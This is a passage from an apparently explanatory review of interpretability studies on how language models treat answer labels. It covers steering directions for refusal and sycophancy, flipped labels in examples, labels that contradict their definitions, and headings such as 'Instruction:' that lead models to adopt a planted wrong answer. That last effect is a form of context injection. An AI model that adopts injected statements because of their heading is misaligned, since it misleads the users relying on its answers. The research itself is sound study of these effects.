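|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | about +3.3 | +1.60 |
| Refusal | about +3.3 | −0.13 |
| Sycophancy | −0.48 | +1.11 |

For refusal, the multiple-choice test suggests strong control, but the written answers don't show it. For sycophancy, the written answers show an effect that the multiple-choice test misses. The 2023 paper already contains a similar pattern. Adding the refusal direction raised the probability of the refusing option from 0.78 to 0.86 in the 13-billion-parameter model but left the score for written answers unchanged at 4.62 in the 7-billion-parameter model. Adding the sycophancy direction slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic option, from 0.63 to 0.60, but raised the score for written answers from 0.58 to 1.26.

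Letters probably don't explain the result for refusal. When Gao and colleagues swapped A and B in the test, the gains for hallucination and refusal stayed between 0.94 and 1.10 times their original size, so these directions did follow the text of the answer. The refusal direction made the models more likely to select a refusal under either letter, but not to write one. The questions may also have left little room for change, since one of the three judges recorded no change in refusal. Swapping letters can show only that a direction promotes an answer's meaning within a list. Testing whether it also changes what the model writes requires written answers.

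### Why steering does not show what the unmodified model follows

On NormBank, the four models gave the right judgement only 47% to 51% of the time without steering, compared with 33% for guessing. The letters might have dominated because the models hadn't understood the questions, so Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 309 pairs of situations that a model judged correctly under all six assignments. The index effect was 1.46 and still exceeded the semantic effect by 0.43.

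This check also separates steering from ordinary choice. A model that gives the right judgement however the researcher assigns the letters is following content, but on the same questions the added vector moved the reply more by letter than by content. The vector can therefore control something other than what the unmodified model follows, even within a single prompt. Gao and colleagues likewise say that their result is not evidence that the model represents an index internally.

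A steering direction can follow something different from what the model follows when it chooses, because steering adds the same vector for every prompt, whatever the model has computed there. Any model that answers with a letter must at some point score each letter, and a vector that reaches those scores will change the reply whether the model based them on content, position or label. The result depends on how the later layers respond to the vector, and gives little information about how the earlier layers made the choice.

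Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using refusal as an example. If changing an activation changes how often a model refuses, the experiment supports the claim that this intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the activation is *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect will extend to new kinds of prompt.

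Interventions can also work by pushing the later layers into states that never occur naturally, as in the toy example of a DAS direction that sets an unused coordinate. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) measured how often this happens in unmodified models. For whole-vector patching, patching along an average difference and DAS, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on such unusual activity. This is reassuring about the methods, but a vector that raises the score of "C" can work entirely through normal activity and still have nothing to do with how the model chose. Copying an activation between two ordinary prompts gives better evidence of how the model chose, because the model computed the copied vector itself while making a choice.

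## Labels whose words contradict the definition or the examples

In the steering tests, reassigning A, B and C gave each letter a new role, but a letter has no meaning of its own that could disagree with that role. A word does. If a prompt attaches "positive" to bad reviews, or defines the option "approve" as "turn the request down", the label leads to one option as a name and to another as a word. Take a prompt with two examples and a new sentence:

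- "The soup was cold" → positive
- "We had a lovely evening" → negative
- "I won't be going back" → ?

When the labels are swapped, a model that treats them as arbitrary names finds the example most like the new sentence, the one about cold soup, and copies its label, "positive". A model that relies on the labels' ordinary meaning picks "negative" because that word describes the new sentence. With the usual labels, both methods give "negative", so a high score on ordinary sentiment examples doesn't show whether the model has learned anything from them.

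### Flipped labels and model size

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) flipped the labels of the examples to test whether models follow the examples or the labels' usual meanings. It used six two-way classification tasks, with 16 examples per class in each prompt, and scored replies against the unflipped labels. A model that ignored the flipped examples would therefore keep its usual accuracy, while one that followed them perfectly would drop, for example, from 90% to 10%.

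The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when the researchers flipped every label in the examples, so it mostly followed the examples. Small models changed little, and no GPT-3 model fell clearly below the 50% expected from guessing. The paper concludes that the ability to override a word's meaning emerges as models get larger. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, weakened this ability. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but their instruction-tuned versions never fell below 50%.

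Smaller models have continued to do poorly with flipped labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models usually do significantly worse with them, even with the most examples tested. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Given eight examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 92.5% of film reviews right under ordinary labels and 47.4% under flipped ones.

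Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't learn flipped labels from a few examples, mainly because the semantic override rate was zero. But this rate counts replies that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model. The 47.4% is more informative, because the other 52.6% of replies followed the examples. These prompts also opened with an instruction to classify the sentiment as positive or negative, which favours the ordinary meaning of the words.

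A score near 50% is hard to interpret. The model might follow the examples on half of the reviews or reply at random. The examples and the words might also influence it strongly and equally, so that small differences between reviews decide the reply. A task with more than two labels gives a little more information. On news stories with four topics, 43.9% of the same model's replies matched the true topic and 20.8% matched the examples. The remaining 35% matched neither, so the conflict also produced plain errors on this task.

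### Inferring the answer and putting it into words

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, used activation patching to study how models handle unusual label words. They proposed that the model first works out the answer (*inference*) and then turns it into one of the prompt's label words (*verbalisation*). In their main task, the model judges whether one sentence implies another.

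- Donor: the examples use the labels "true" and "false". In the new pair the implication holds, and the model replies "true".
- Recipient: the examples use "cat" in place of "true" and "dog" in place of "false". In a different new pair the implication fails, and the model replies "dog".

The researchers copied the last token's activation from the donor into the recipient, one layer at a time. The table shows which reply dominated at each stage in Gemma-7B.

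| What the copied activation holds | What later layers do with it | Reply | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the reply depends on yet | answer the recipient's own question | dog | 1–17 |
| The answer, "the implication holds" | put it into the recipient's words | cat | 18–20 |
| The finished word | write it | true | 21–27 |

The reply "cat" combines the donor's answer with the recipient's vocabulary, and the model does not give it in either unpatched run. With nearly every set of label words, at least 70% of patches at layers 18 to 20 produced this combined reply. Guessing would produce it half the time, so the lowest of these rates are only moderately strong evidence. The same sequence appeared in three other models, the largest being Llama-3.1-70B, and in sentiment and news-topic tasks.

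The patch would also produce "cat" if the activation carried only the donor's sentence pair and later layers computed the answer from it. To test this, Tao and colleagues used "true" and "false" in both prompts but gave the donor a different task, such as detecting negation. The recipient's examples still showed the implication task, so if later layers computed the answer, the patched reply should fit that task. Instead, it often gave the answer to the donor's task. The rate of such replies exceeded 50% in all settings but one, although it varied considerably between tasks, and Tao and colleagues treat this result as weaker evidence than the main experiment.

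In the middle layers, then, the last token seems to hold an answer that doesn't depend on the label word. The experiment doesn't show how later layers arrive at "cat". They might convert "the implication holds" into the recipient's word for it, or locate examples in which it held and copy their label.

It also does not show what happens when a label's meaning contradicts its role. The label sets included "yes" and "no", "good" and "bad", and "foo" and "bar", but never "true" and "false" with their meanings swapped. Results from the news task hint that meaning can override the labels. Some patched replies there were "science", "technology" or "politics", which describe the donor's answer but are not among the labels in the recipient's examples.

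### Splitting the preference into examples and word meaning

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, made the meanings of labels conflict with the examples and measured how strongly each influenced the reply. They studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, all without instruction tuning. Each prompt had twelve examples of a distinction, such as sentences about animals versus sentences about food. The researchers wrote every prompt in four versions, each with a different pair of labels: symbols such as "foo" and "bar", rare words, natural words such as "animal" and "food", and the same natural words swapped.

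They measured the model's preference as a *margin*, the log probability of the correct label minus the log probability of the other label. The correct label is the one that fits the examples, so when the labels are swapped, "animal" is correct for a sentence about food. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. A margin of one nat means the correct label is $e \approx 2.72$ times as probable as the other, and two nats means about 7.4 times.

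Let $R$ be the part of the margin that comes from retrieving labels from the examples and $P$ the part that comes from the words' prior meaning. With natural labels both favour the correct answer, and with exchanged labels they oppose each other:

$$M_{\text{natural}} = R + P, \qquad M_{\text{exchanged}} = R - P.$$

Half the sum of the two margins is therefore $R$, and half the difference is $P$. Qwen's average margins were 5.40 nats with natural labels and 0.35 with exchanged ones, which gives

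$$R = \frac{5.40 + 0.35}{2} \approx 2.87, \qquad P = \frac{5.40 - 0.35}{2} \approx 2.52.$$

Suppose the new sentence is about food. With natural labels, the examples and the word's meaning both favour "food", and at the average margin it is about 220 times as probable as "animal". With exchanged labels, the examples favour "animal" by 2.87 nats and the meaning favours "food" by 2.52. The difference of 0.35 nats makes "animal" only 1.4 times as probable as "food", or 59% to 41% if we ignore all other words. In the three models, $R$ was about 2.7 to 2.9 nats and $P$ about 2.2 to 2.7.

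This explains how a model can seem unaffected by flipped labels even when both cues affect it strongly. But the split is calculated from two averages, and it assumes that the examples have an equally strong effect in both versions of the prompt. If a model gave less weight to examples that contradict the usual meanings of the label words, $R$ would be the average of two different effects, and $P$ would include half the difference between them.

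Retrieval depends partly on the labels. With symbols and rare words, whose meanings favour neither answer, Qwen's margins were 1.62 and 1.57 nats. If retrieval worked equally well with any label, $R$ would be about that size with natural words, but it was 2.87. Natural words evidently make the examples more effective, as well as favouring one answer through their meaning.

### What remains when only the named heads are kept

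Gao and Gao trace $R$ to a lookup that uses labels as names. In Qwen, about twenty attention heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence, such as "food", into the vector of the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare the new sentence's class with these stored classes and copy the labels whose classes match. The stored class acts as the attention key and the label as the value, which is the information a head copies from a token it attends to.

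Patching experiments support this division. When the researchers swapped invented labels throughout a prompt, 86% of the effect on Qwen's margin ran through the values at the label tokens in the upper layers. When they changed an example sentence to the other class but kept its label, the effect ran mainly through the keys. A label's vector can therefore encode both the label itself and the class of the sentence it followed, and the model uses the two for different purposes.

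Gao and Gao tested whether the heads they had identified were enough by keeping only those heads and replacing every other head's output at the last token with its output from another prompt of the same kind. When the labels were natural or exchanged words, the heads found on arbitrary labels preserved only 24% of $R$ in Qwen, 44% in SmolLM3 and 47% in Llama. They then searched for more heads on the word-label prompts. The enlarged set in Qwen, 189 of its 1,152 heads, preserved nearly all of $R$, while 189 random heads preserved none. The enlarged sets in Llama and SmolLM3 preserved 86% and 81% when the other heads' outputs were replaced with average outputs.

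These figures are high partly because the researchers chose some of the added heads using the same prompts. They also measure only the last step of the lookup. All other tokens ran normally, so the label tokens still received their stored classes from the full model.

The evidence about $P$ is less clear. Gao and Gao say that the influence of word meaning lies outside the circuit, partly because removing most of the computation outside attention hurt natural labels much more than symbols (3.8 nats against 1.1). But keeping only the named heads did not remove $P$. In instruction-tuned Qwen, $P$ was 6.75 nats in the full model. Keeping only the 189 named heads raised it by 0.88, while keeping only a random set of the same size lowered it by 5.98. Some of the named heads must therefore help word meaning to influence the reply. They may supply the class of the new sentence, which the rest of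 the network then turns into the word for that class.

### What the circuit adds to the flipped-label result

Gao and Gao also repeated the measurements on four sizes of Qwen3. The *brakes* in the table are heads whose removal raises $P$, so in the intact model they weaken the effect of the word's meaning. The last row is the sum of the effects of removing them one at a time. All values are in nats.

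| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with natural labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin with exchanged labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Retrieval from examples, $R$ | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Word meaning, $P$ | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Summed effect of the brakes on $P$ | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |

The 2023 study described small models as ignoring the flipped labels. The smallest Qwen model does use them. Its examples contribute 1.07 nats, but the words' meaning cancels this almost exactly. Both influences grow with model size, and $R$ grows faster. Gao and Gao found retrieval heads and heads that act as brakes at every size. A larger model can therefore start to follow flipped labels because the balance between existing parts shifts, without acquiring a new part.

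They single out the brakes because the brakes' summed effect rises with the exchanged-label margin. However, the summed effect of the heads that retrieve labels also rises with each increase in model size, from 2.08 to 5.94 nats. Four models from one family are not enough to tell which of the two is responsible for the rising margin, or whether both just increase as larger models become more skilled.

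Instruction tuning multiplied both $R$ and $P$ in Qwen3-4B by about 2.5. Gao and Gao see this as consistent with the earlier finding that tuned models still rely partly on the meaning of flipped labels. But the 2023 study found that tuning made models less likely to follow the examples. In Qwen3-4B, the exchanged-label margin rose from 0.35 to about 0.55 nats, so the tuned model was no less likely to follow them. The effect of tuning may therefore depend on the model and the training.

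### Labels that contradict their definitions

A prompt can also set a label's role with a written definition. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, studied small models that return a probability for each option and write no text. The user gives each option a label and a definition, such as "billing: invoices, payments and refunds" for sorting customer messages. The researchers tested three versions of an open model called LAYA and a separate one called VON. They also tested ordinary language models by comparing how probable each label was as a continuation of the prompt.

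Each question appeared with three kinds of label. *Aligned* labels are the usual names, *arbitrary* labels are A and B, and *contradicting* labels put each definition under another option's name, so the definition of a good review might appear under "negative". Only the labels change, so a model that used only the definitions would score the same with all three kinds.

The ordinary questions come from three public datasets on sentiment and on whether one statement follows from another. The policy questions come from PolicyBench, which the researchers built so that the labels alone give no clue to the answer. Its options are "escalate" and "hold", and only the definitions state which customer messages to escalate. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two of the LAYA versions and the other main models.

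| Model | Ordinary: aligned | Arbitrary | Contradicting | Policy: aligned | Arbitrary | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA-TD | 84.9 | 79.7 | 13.6 | 74.2 | 89.3 | 83.6 |
| LAYA-EN | 86.7 | 81.2 | 12.4 | 79.1 | 86.9 | 53.0 |
| VON | 85.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75.5 | 77.6 | 20.7 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | – | 78.9 | 90.9 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6 | 66.2 | 45.2 | 63.8 | 51.4 | 50.0 |
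| Mistral-7B | 83.3 | 79.1 | 52.9 | 72.3 | 87.7 | 86.7 |

On ordinary questions, LAYA-TD follows the words in the label, and the definition has little effect when both are present. It scored 13.6% when the labels contradicted the definitions, far below the 56.9% it scored when neither was informative. The model can use definitions, since it scored 79.7% with A and B as labels, but it scored 85.6% with informative labels and no definitions. Mistral and Llama are closer to an even split between label and definition.

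Azizi and colleagues acknowledge that the contradicting request is ambiguous, because the same option is labelled "negative" and described as a good review. They therefore rely more on the comparison between aligned and arbitrary labels, where the label and description don't conflict. In the policy questions, replacing "escalate" and "hold" with A and B raised LAYA-TD's accuracy by 15 percentage points. An instruction to ignore the labels raised it by only 1.4 points.

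Contradicting labels had no consistent effect on the policy questions, probably because a review can be "positive" in itself, whereas whether to "escalate" a customer's message depends on the policy. The label's wording can still reduce the message's influence on the answer. With contradicting labels, LAYA-EN gave 94% of messages the same answer it gave to an empty message.

### Why a model at chance cannot show the effect

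Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 50% on the policy questions with all three kinds of label. The right answers are evenly divided between the two options, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50% whatever the labels. The steady score doesn't show that the model ignores labels, because it couldn't apply the policy with any of them. On ordinary questions, which it can answer, contradicting labels cut its accuracy from 75.5% to 20.7%.

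Azizi and colleagues also attribute Llama's scores of 51.4% and 50.0% to an inability to do the task. But Llama got 75.3% right when the labels were "alpha" and "beta", and about 84% when the researchers exchanged A and B between the two definitions, so it can evidently apply the policies. With the original letters, it chose one option for 98.6% of messages, which looks more like a preference for a letter than an inability to read the definitions. A score at chance therefore doesn't measure the effect of label meaning, but testing other labels can show whether the model lacks the skill or some preference is hiding it.

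### Removing the label from the input

VON's scores are identical because its software gives the network only the definitions and uses the labels afterwards to name the result. LAYA's software writes each option as the label followed by the definition. Azizi and colleagues added the labels to VON's input and removed them from LAYA's, without retraining either model.

Removing the labels from LAYA-TD's input made the requests identical for all three kinds of label, so its accuracy was the same for all three. On ordinary questions it was 80.7%, slightly below the 84.9% with helpful labels but far above the 13.6% with contradicting ones. On policy questions it was 89.1%, much better than with the labels "escalate" and "hold".

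Adding labels to VON's input lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions with contradicting labels from 85.1% to 22.8%. This is stronger evidence that a model can treat a label as a claim about the task. VON's software normally keeps labels out of the input, so the model has presumably had little chance to learn that the word before the colon is only a name. It seems to treat that word as part of the task's description and to give it more weight than the definition that follows.

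An earlier study of Jev, the commercial model whose request format LAYA and VON copy, attributed its sensitivity to option names to the part of the network that scores the options. That can't be the whole cause in the open models, because the effect appeared and disappeared while this part stayed the same, and ordinary language models without it showed the effect too. Azizi and colleagues did not test Jev.

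### Labels that describe the role of a text

Words such as "Instruction:" and "Example:" describe the text that follows rather than name an option, and they can determine whether a model uses that text. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) put a statement before each of 500 exam questions, saying that a particular wrong answer was correct. They changed only the word in front of the statement. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model adopted the wrong answer.

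| Model | Accuracy without the statement | "Instruction:" | No label | "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 95.6 | 72.4 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4 | 74.8 | 44.6 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.0 | 81.2 | 61.0 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 29.4 | 85.4 | 73.4 | 32.0 |

The question after the statement doesn't mention the label, so the label can affect the answer only by changing how the model treats the statement. It is reasonable to ignore a statement marked "Example:", because it could just illustrate the format of a reply. The low rates may therefore reflect a correct reading of the prompt.

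It is less clear that the effect of "Instruction:" comes from its meaning in every model. Llama adopted the wrong answer on 88.4% of questions when the invented word "Zorple:" came before the statement, slightly more often than with "Instruction:". In Llama, any unfamiliar heading may be enough to raise adoption, and only the effect of "Example:" clearly comes from its meaning.

GPT-5.5 responds to both labels when one is nested inside the other. In a separate run, it adopted 82.6% of the statements marked "Reference:" and 11.0% of those marked "Example:". The rate was 28.2% when "Reference:" was inside an "Example:" block and 26.2% when "Example:" was inside a "Reference:" block. "Example:" therefore limited adoption as either the outer or the inner label, though less strongly than it did alone.

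An instruction can also refer to a label of this kind by name. When the final instruction told GPT-5.5 to answer based on the reference above, the model adopted 99.6% of the statements marked "Reference:", up from 80.2% in the main test. Its rate for statements marked "Example:" also rose, from 11.4% to 26.8%. The instruction therefore encouraged the model to use the statement under either label, but a large gap between the labels remained.

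To be misled by a statement, the model also needs to be able to reuse it directly. In arithmetic problems with a misleading earlier solution, GPT-5.5 never adopted the wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that having to derive an answer independently protects the model.

The experiments measured replies and output probabilities but did not patch activations, so it isn't known where the model stores the statement's role. It might store the role in the activations of the statement's tokens, or it might use the label only when it answers. To find out, a researcher could copy the activations of the statement's tokens, but not the label's, from an "Example:" prompt into an otherwise identical "Instruction:" prompt. If adoption fell even though the second prompt still contained the word "Instruction:", the model must have stored the role in the statement's activations.
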